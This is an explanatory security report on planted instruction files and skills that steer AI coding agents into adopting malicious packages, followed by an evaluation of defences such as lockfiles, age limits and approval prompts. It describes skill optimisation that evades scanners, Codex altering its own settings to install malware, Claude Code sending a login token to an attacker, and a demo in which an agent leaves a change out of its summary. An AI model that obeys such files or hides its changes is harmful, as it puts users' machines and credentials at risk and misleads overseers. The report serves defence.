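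Across the five models, an average of 83 percent of answers depended on the planted package awesome_numpy, slightly more than the 79 percent for awesome_request on comparable tasks. These results give little support to the idea that numpy is harder to replace, but answers that depended on awesome_numpy could also have used the real numpy.

A skill developed on one model often worked on another. Among the code models, many source-target pairs had success rates above 80 percent, and some reached 100. Skills transferred less well to Phi-4-mini, which was also hard to steer with a skill developed on it. Liu and colleagues conclude that using a variety of models won't stop the attack. The evidence is strongest within the Qwen family, whose members probably share much of their training, and the study included no commercial models.

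The skills also worked on tasks that the search hadn't used, including tasks involving other libraries. Longer skills usually weakened the attack by surrounding the added passage with more text. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack's success rate fell from 94 percent with a short skill to 58 percent with a medium one. The largest model's rate stayed at 100 percent until the longest skill, which lowered it to 94 percent.

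### What the scanners found

Liu and colleagues used several tools that detect malicious skills to scan skills made for each of the five models. Two static scanners, which examine the text and any code without running them, found nothing. A third flagged the skills but rated them low risk. Of four tools that use language models or other learned classifiers, only Snyk Agent Red Teaming identified the skills as malicious. SandyClaw, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and records what happens, detected them all.

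The misses are striking because the search wasn't designed to hide anything. A scanner that looks for stolen credentials or dangerous commands may find neither in a skill that only recommends a package. The two successes are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how often the same tools flag harmless skills.

The researchers then gave the search the reasons listed in the warnings from the two tools that had detected the skill. On the smaller Qwen model, the revised skill passed Snyk's tool without a warning, and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revision also reduced the attack's success rate from 90 to 66 percent.

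The attacker also couldn't hide the package name completely. Light disguises had little effect on the attack's success rate, and replacing the name with a hint that let the model work it out reduced the rate moderately. Removing the name or leaving only its initials reduced the rate to zero on every model. A working skill must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the name, which a reviewer can look for.

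### The file in the Downloads folder

Liu and colleagues built their skills for an experiment, but Forever Security found an instruction file on a customer's computer that directed OpenAI's Codex to install function-color, a malicious npm package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, describes the file, which was named AGENTS.md and was in the Downloads folder, where a coding agent had started a session.

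Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says its software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, function-color belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. npm has since removed the package.

Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, repeated the attack in tests. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command.

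The researchers report that Codex ran the malware in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. Neither Help Net Security nor Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* gives the number of attempts. If Codex ran the command in 10 of 11 attempts, the true rate could be from about 62 to 98 percent. If it did so in 91 of 100, the true rate could be from about 84 to 95 percent.

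In a separate test without a planted package, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that got Claude Code to send the user's login token to their server about half the time.

### Why the long document worked

Codex refused a short request to install the package, but the planted file was 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that the installation step came near the end, presented as tool setup before the user's task. In a long guide, the instruction looks like one of many project conventions and a normal way to begin work, whereas a short request leaves the agent little to consider except whether to install an unknown package.

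This explanation is plausible, but the long file differed from the short request in tone and in the stated reason for the installation, as well as in length. A test of length alone would vary only the amount of harmless text around the same installation step.

In the Dependency Steering experiments, by contrast, a longer skill usually weakened the attack. One possible reason is that the smaller open models seldom objected to the recommendation, so extra text only distracted them from it. Codex did object to the bare request, and the extra text may have made the request seem ordinary.

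### How the file might have arrived

Forever could not determine how the file got onto the customer's computer. Its main theory is that the file came from a web page, since a page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or asking permission. Clubic reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files there by default without asking where to put each one, and that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration using a harmless file. Operating systems usually ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but they don't apply that protection to a plain text file.

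The demonstration proves that a website could have delivered the file, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes delivery from a compromised website as the researchers' assumption. The user could also have downloaded the file as part of something else, another program could have written it, or an agent could have fetched it while browsing. Forever found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser.

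A package can also create an instruction file. In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file during project setup. The file contained instructions for Codex to insert a delay into the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. This order is the reverse of the Downloads folder case, where the file came first and led the agent to the package.

### The vendors' responses

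Forever's researchers argue that there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as intended. Clubic reports that the companies advise starting an agent in the relevant project's folder, never in Downloads, and keeping approval prompts and the sandbox turned on. This leaves the user to judge which folders are safe.

OpenAI responded more specifically to the NVIDIA demonstration. It acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack didn't add much to the risk from an already compromised dependency. That conclusion is reasonable when the attacker's code is already running on the machine, but it doesn't cover the Downloads case, in which the attacker could start with only a text file.

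The prompt that asks users whether they trust a project folder was also the reason Anthropic and Microsoft gave for declining Forever's reports about the browsers built into their coding products, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Weizman objects that an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone accepts the prompt. His objection is stronger for Downloads, because that folder's contents keep changing after the user trusts it.

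### A benchmark and a real file

Liu and colleagues measured only whether a model named the package, while Forever tested whether Codex ran the attacker's command, so Forever's 90 percent covers both adoption and installation. The closest precedent for Forever's test is Wang and colleagues' experiment with rule files, which also followed the planted package through to running code.

The benchmark is better for comparing attacks because it shows how much a plain recommendation achieved, how much the search added, and where the method failed. But it tested small models on single requests, and they could not look up the package or ask the user about it. Forever tested a commercial agent with a file apparently made for a real attack.

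The lack of a control matters less for Forever than it would in the benchmark, because Codex is very unlikely to install function-color by chance during an unrelated task. The missing details about the number of attempts, the model and the permission settings matter more. KIberblick cautions that Forever's article is partly advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

Forever's customer data suggests that a coding agent would often read such a file. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times. But those customers had bought software to monitor agents, so they may use agents more than other companies do. The figures also count only opportunities for an attack, and the published case involves one planted file on one computer.

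## Which defences stop the planted package

Forever's software stopped function-color only after the agent had tried to install it. Defenders can act earlier by keeping false pages out of a documentation service or by getting the assistant to reject the package name. Keeping false pages out protects everyone who uses the service, while a control at installation works wherever the package name came from.

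### Proving who wrote a guide

Context Hub let contributors label their own guides "official". LAP recommends replacing the label with cryptographic proof that the contributor controls the company's domain, a check that Shmueli's false guide would fail. To submit an official Stripe guide, for example, a contributor might have to sign it with a key published on stripe.com.

Such a proof shows only who controls the domain. The faulty llms.txt files that Hertz and his colleagues found would pass, because they were on the companies' own sites. A page from someone who had bought an expired domain would pass too. The documentation service must also decide how to handle guides that have no proof, because many libraries have no company behind them and Context Hub exists largely to collect guides from volunteers. If the service kept those guides and marked them unverified, agents could still retrieve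 them, and LAP didn't test whether such a mark would make an agent more careful.

LAP's own tool instead compiles its documentation by fixed rules from companies' official API specifications, which are structured descriptions of the requests an online service accepts and the responses it returns. These specifications normally have no installation section, so an attacker has no obvious place to put a false package name. But if the documentation doesn't name a package, the agent has to rely on its training or search elsewhere for one. The method also doesn't suit libraries such as matplotlib, which run on the developer's machine and have no online service to specify. Shmueli tested only Context Hub, so the case for his alternative rests on its design.

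### Checking package names before publication

LAP also recommends that Context Hub scan each guide for executable instructions and unverified package references when it builds the collection. Executable instructions are a poor warning sign, because almost every legitimate guide has an installation command. Package references are more useful, because a scanner could extract each name from the commands and import lines and check whether it exists on the registry. This would have caught both of Shmueli's guides, since neither planted package existed, but an attacker could pass the scan by registering the name first.

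A stricter scanner would compare each package's publisher with the library's. It couldn't reject every mismatch, because an honest Stripe guide might well include Flask, a popular web framework that Stripe doesn't publish, in its installation command, as the false one did. The scanner could accept the library's own packages and well-established ones, and send the rest to a reviewer, who would have one package to investigate in the false Stripe guide.

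The service would have to repeat the scan, because an owner can delete a package after the guide appears. None of this helps an assistant that searches the live web, where nobody reviews pages before publication. The operator of such an assistant can filter or rerank the results, but those methods mostly detect text written to manipulate the ranking, so they may miss a plainly worded false requirement.

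### Relying on the assistant's judgment

A code assistant may reject a planted package even after reading the page that recommends it. Opus kept Shmueli's planted packages out of the code in every run, while Haiku adopted them every time. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a more cautious model, but even Opus 4.8 sometimes installed a planted package when a vendor's real site named it.

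Search tools could give a model the information it lacks. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, Park tested whether they reduce the number of invented packages. He gave 100 web-development tasks to eleven models, then manually ran the ten worst tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The coding agents invented about half as many names as the models alone. Cursor invented even fewer with three added MCP servers, but it still invented some.

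Park describes the Cursor setup as checking each package against a live index, but its three servers supplied documentation, web search and help with planning. None looked packages up directly on PyPI, which may explain some of the errors. In one task, Cursor listed serverless-python-requirements as a Python package, although it is an npm plugin. The documentation server was Context7, which Noma later showed could deliver text written by an attacker.

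Some of Park's tasks are closer to poisoned documentation than he suggests. A language model wrote them, and three of the five examples he prints include instructions to use libraries that don't exist. One named a "Nebula framework" and a database tool called StarDB, with release dates for both. Codex put both in its list of packages, along with two other nonexistent libraries from the same request. These names came from the user's request, which an agent has more reason to trust than a web page, but the result shows that an agent may not check a name it is given.

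### Using a second model as a detector

An operator can also have a separate model look for signs of an attack. Ye and colleagues tried this in ImportSnare. They gave DeepSeek-v3 the retrieved documents, the complete prompt for the code-writing model, or that model's output, and asked whether the material contained harmful code or suspicious libraries.

Ye and colleagues rank the results without giving percentages. The detector did best on the full prompt. It did less well on outputs, although these were the cheapest to check, and its success rate on documents was low. They call the method partially effective and conclude that it costs too much and misses too many attacks.

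The low detection rate for documents may partly come from how it was calculated. The paper's explanation is that not all the documents were poisoned, which suggests that the total included clean ones. If so, a perfect detector would have scored only 74 percent for matplotlib_safe, because an average of 7.42 of the ten documents were poisoned. For uuid_safe, the highest possible score would have been 17 percent. The same problem could affect the rate for outputs, since most responses didn't import the planted package.

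The discussion also leaves out how often the detector flagged clean material, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 retrieves a poisoned document, and a detector catches 80 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of clean requests. In a million requests, it would catch 80 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred warnings would be real, so developers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

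DeepSeek-v3 was also one of the models that ImportSnare fooled. It can still be useful as a detector, because a model may follow a recommendation while writing code but object when asked about it directly. However, a detector with the same training as the assistant is likely to have the same knowledge gaps. The attacker in this test also made no attempt to evade detection. In a study of malicious skills, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees a detector's reasons can rewrite the text to evade the detector.

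### Intercepting the installation command

Some coding agents let other software inspect an action before the agent carries it out. Chen's plugin, Atuin, uses this feature whenever an agent is about to write a file such as requirements.txt or run an installation command. It looks up the packages in a database and can allow the action, block it, correct the package name or version, or ask the agent to try again. In a demonstration, a user mistyped a package name and the plugin stopped the agent from installing a malicious package.

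This is a good place for a check because it catches the name whether it came from a manual, a skill or the user. But the check depends on its database, and a new planted package won't be on a list of known malware. Chen doesn't report how often the plugin misses malicious packages or blocks good ones. Automatic correction is also risky, since a company's private package could look like an invented name.

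### Existence and similarity

The simplest check is to confirm that a package exists, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. Park warns of this and cites ccxt-mexc-futures, a malicious package that he describes as a real case of slopsquatting. He still recommends telling assistants to confirm that each package exists before they finish their code. This is worth doing as long as nobody approves a package just because it exists.

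Name-similarity checks are little use against stripe-checkout-guard, because the full name isn't similar to any spelling of "stripe". A registry could flag every name that contains a well-known brand, but it would also flag many legitimate add-ons.

### Waiting before installing

A minimum package age gives scanners and researchers time to find malware before developers install it. pnpm, an alternative to npm that uses the same registry, offers this setting. According to its account of the setting, registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour of publication. Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, explains in *pnpm 11.0* that the new version sets a default minimum age of one day. Python developers can get a similar effect with uv, a newer alternative to pip, which can ignore anything published after a chosen date.

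The default in pnpm offers limited protection, especially against a newly planted package. According to the release notes for pnpm 11.1.3, if the installer ends up selecting a version that is too new, it adds that version to a list of exceptions, prints one message and installs it. With an established package, pnpm can normally use an older version instead, but a package that first appeared an hour ago has none.

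pnpm has a stricter mode that asks the user to approve all packages newer than the minimum age at once, or stops with an error if there is no interactive terminal, as on a build server. pnpm turns this mode on when the user sets a minimum age explicitly. A developer who writes the default value of 1,440 minutes into the settings therefore gets much better protection than one who leaves the setting alone. A coding agent that runs commands without an interactive terminal should also get the error, but if it can edit the project's settings, it could add an exception for the package itself.

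The April release candidate of pnpm 11 prompted programmers to debate whether a waiting period helps detection (InfoQ, 2026). Security companies scan new packages without waiting for victims, and ReversingLabs detected PromptMink's first payload that way. This weakens the possible objection that nobody would encounter the malware during the delay if everybody waited. The stronger objection is that detection can take much longer than a day. npm removed PromptMink's first payload 12 days after ReversingLabs began detecting it, and function-color went unnoticed for about two years.

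The benefit depends on how quickly somebody finds the package. If the chance of removal is h per day, the chance that a malicious package survives a waiting period of A days is

P(survives) = (1 − h)^A

A seven-day wait leaves less than 1 percent of malicious packages available if each has a 50 percent chance of being removed per day, but 93 percent if the daily chance is 1 percent. Both rates are invented, but a planted package with few users would probably be removed more slowly than a hijacked popular library.

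Waiting also delays security fixes. Kochan describes a partial solution, a pnpm command that finds known vulnerabilities and exempts the corrected versions from the age limit.

### Approved lists and private registries

An approved list permits only packages that someone in the organization has accepted. A private registry can enforce the list by hosting only those packages, provided the installer can't fall back on the public registry. The planted package then fails to install, however convincing the documentation was.

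Ye and colleagues object that strict lists could strengthen assistants' preference for a few popular libraries. The concern is reasonable if an operator approves only the most downloaded packages. A company can instead approve packages on request, after reviewing the code and the publisher, so that small, useful libraries can also be approved. The main drawback is the time reviewers need. If reviews take a week, developers will look for ways around them.

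A list of approved packages also has to cover indirect dependencies. In the PromptMink campaign, a reviewer could have examined the first version of @solana-launchpad/sdk and found nothing wrong, because the attackers added the malicious dependency later. Approving specific versions, along with everything they install, would have blocked that update until somebody reviewed it.

### Lockfiles with hashes

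A lockfile records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. It usually also stores a hash of each package file, a short value calculated from the file's contents, which changes if they do. An installer in locked mode rejects any file whose hash doesn't match and doesn't install packages missing from the lockfile. pip offers similar protection when a requirements file includes hashes.

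A lockfile offers little protection when a developer first adds the planted package. The installer downloads the attacker's file and records its hash in the lockfile, so colleagues who install from that lockfile get the same malicious file. The lockfile is more useful if the recorded version is harmless, because the attacker can't replace it with a harmful one unless somebody updates the lockfile. An unexpected package also appears as a new line in the lockfile's changes, where a reviewer who reads them can notice it.

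Lockfiles can carry a risky choice from one machine to another. If an agent on a laptop with no minimum package age adds a package published ten minutes ago, the company's build server might install it from the lockfile without checking its age. pnpm 11.1.3 prevents this by checking every lockfile entry against the server's own minimum age before downloading anything.

### Blocking install scripts

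npm v12 and pnpm 11 both block install scripts that nobody has approved. In Socket's account, almost every worm and credential stealer that hit npm since late 2025 ran at installation, so the change should stop or delay many attacks that rely on speed. GitHub put the new behavior behind warnings in npm 11.16.0, so that developers could see which packages would be affected before they upgraded.

Blocking install scripts does much less against a planted package, whose code can still run when the developer's program imports it. A coding agent may also be able to approve the scripts itself. In pnpm 11, the approval command accepts package names directly, without prompting, which Kochan lists as a convenience for automated use.

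### Sandboxes

Park recommends installing assistant-suggested packages in a sandbox, such as a temporary container or virtual machine, that is reset after each run and can connect only to approved addresses. If the sandbox contains no real passwords, the malware has little to steal.

The developer's program eventually has to leave the sandbox. If requirements.txt still lists the planted package, the production server will install it and give it access to real payment data. Changes to CLAUDE.md also leave the sandbox when the developer commits them. Malware can wait until it finds something worth taking, so a test run with no suspicious activity is weak evidence that a package is safe. Network limits help most if the list of approved addresses is short. An attacker may be able to send data through a permitted site, as Noma's demonstration did with GitHub.

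### Asking a person

A coding agent can ask the developer for approval before it installs anything. The usual objection is that people end up accepting every prompt, as Weizman said of the prompt about trusted folders.

Asking the developer to approve every command makes the important prompt easy to miss. If an agent asks 50 times a day and only one request a week involves an unfamiliar package, the developer will see about 250 prompts in a working week and should refuse one at most. The developer would be more likely to read that prompt if the agent asked only about packages new to the project. pnpm's strict mode also reduces the number of prompts, by grouping all the packages that were published too recently into one.

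The approval prompt should also show each package's age, its publisher and the page that recommended it, since these details would give the developer a reason to stop at a planted package. The installation command in Shmueli's Stripe guide listed the planted package beside stripe and flask, so a developer who saw only the command might approve all three.

### stripe-checkout-guard at three moments

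Suppose Context Hub has accepted Shmueli's Stripe guide and an agent has written stripe-checkout-guard into a project's requirements file. An attacker then registers the name on PyPI and publishes a package that works as described but steals keys when a program imports it. Nobody reports it for six months. The two rows on package age apply pnpm's rules by analogy, because pnpm doesn't install Python packages.

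| Control | While the name is unregistered | One hour after registration | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Name-similarity check | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| One-day minimum age, pnpm's default mode | Nothing to install | Installs it with a message | Installs it |
| One-day minimum age, strict mode | Nothing to install | Asks the user or stops | Installs it |
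| Approved list or private registry | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it unless a reviewer has approved it |
| Existing lockfile in locked mode | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it unless somebody has updated the lockfile |
| Blocked install scripts | Nothing to run | Stops the scripts, but the import still runs | Stops the scripts, but the import still runs |
| Sandbox | Nothing to run | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
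| Asking Stripe whether it knows the package | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |

An existence check rejects an unregistered package name but accepts it once an attacker registers it, which is when the package becomes dangerous. An unchanged requirements file that caused an error on Monday can therefore install malware on Tuesday, and a developer who sees the error disappear may assume that somebody has fixed the problem. Deleting the unknown name as soon as the installation fails is much safer than trying again later.

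The age limit stops the package only in strict mode, and only for its first day. An attacker can avoid that delay by registering the name before submitting the guide. The limit would also delay a later malicious version by a day, but the installer would normally choose an older version in the meantime.

Human approval is hard to classify in the table because the evidence reviewers see changes over time. An hour after the package is published, its registry page shows one version and today's date, which should worry a reviewer. After six months, the page may show several versions and thousands of downloads, including those of earlier victims. A reviewer who relies on age and popularity could then add the package to the approved list.

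Asking Stripe whether it recognises the package is the only check whose result doesn't depend on what the attacker publishes. It is also the hardest to automate, and a package isn't necessarily malicious just because Stripe won't vouch for it. But here the guide claimed that Stripe's checkout needed the package, so the claim would be false if Stripe had never heard of it.

### What signed provenance proves

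A package can carry provenance, a signed record of the source repository and build system that produced it. Installers and registries can verify the signature automatically, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the package is trustworthy, as an attack in May 2026 showed.

On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes, according to the project's own report, summarized in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Each package received two, according to GitLab's vulnerability database. The malware was a worm, and it went on to reach more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath (SLSA, 2026).

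Every malicious TanStack version had valid provenance, because the attackers had used TanStack's real build system. SLSA describes the attack in three stages:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's repository on GitHub. A badly configured automated check ran their code with the trust that GitHub normally gives to the repository's own code.
2. That code placed altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. TanStack's release process then loaded them.
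3. During the release, the attackers' code took a temporary identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish and sign the packages.

The signed records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a user who required those exact details would still have accepted the malware. The one clue SLSA found elsewhere was that both release runs had failed despite producing packages. An alert for that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes, but the standard verification tools don't check for it.

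Several reports said the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3, which requires builds to be isolated from one another and from the signing keys. SLSA disputes this, saying that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which authenticates the record without requiring isolation, and that a Level 3 system would have blocked the poisoned cache. Even Level 3 only guarantees that the build system faithfully turned the source code into a package, not that the source code is harmless.

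The creator of a planted package can put malicious code in their own repository, build it on an isolated service and get a valid record without breaking into anyone's build system. SLSA also discusses independent rebuilding, in which someone else builds the package from the same source and compares the results. That could have exposed the TanStack versions, because the malware wasn't in the project's source, but the planted package would pass because its malware is in the source.

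Provenance can still show that a package presented as a company's own came from somewhere else. An attacker can't produce a provenance record from a repository they don't control, so stripe-checkout-guard could not have a valid record naming Stripe's repository. If a guide presents a package as Stripe's own, a tool can compare the repository in the record with the company's and reject a mismatch. The tool has to know which repository to expect, and if it shows only a green checkmark for valid provenance, the developer has to make the comparison.

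### What documentation owners can do

A company can prevent some of these attacks by registering the package names that people and models are likely to associate with it. These include every package name in its documentation, the names of its commands and import modules, and names that assistants repeatedly invent when asked about its products. On npm, claiming the company's scope reserves every package name within that scope.

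Chen's lab registered a package name that a coding model often invented. It then published versions with no executable code. The package received more than 500 downloads in 20 days, not counting copies made by mirror servers. The lab then deleted every version but kept a placeholder, so that nobody else could take the name and assistants had nothing to install.

Reserving package names can't stop an attacker who can pick any name. If Stripe claimed stripe-checkout-guard, a new false guide could use stripe-payment-shield instead. Registering hundreds of possible names would also fill the registry with empty packages, the kind of burden Ingram complained about after Birsan's tests. It makes more sense to reserve only names that already appear in documentation or that models produce often.

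Companies can also audit the installation commands they have published. A program can collect their web pages, READMEs, llms.txt files and skills, extract each package name and web address, and check that the company or another expected publisher still controls each one. The company should repeat the audit on a schedule, and before renaming or deleting a package or letting a domain expire.

When the audit finds an unclaimed package name, the company should register the name before correcting the page, because agents will keep finding the old name in copies of the page elsewhere.
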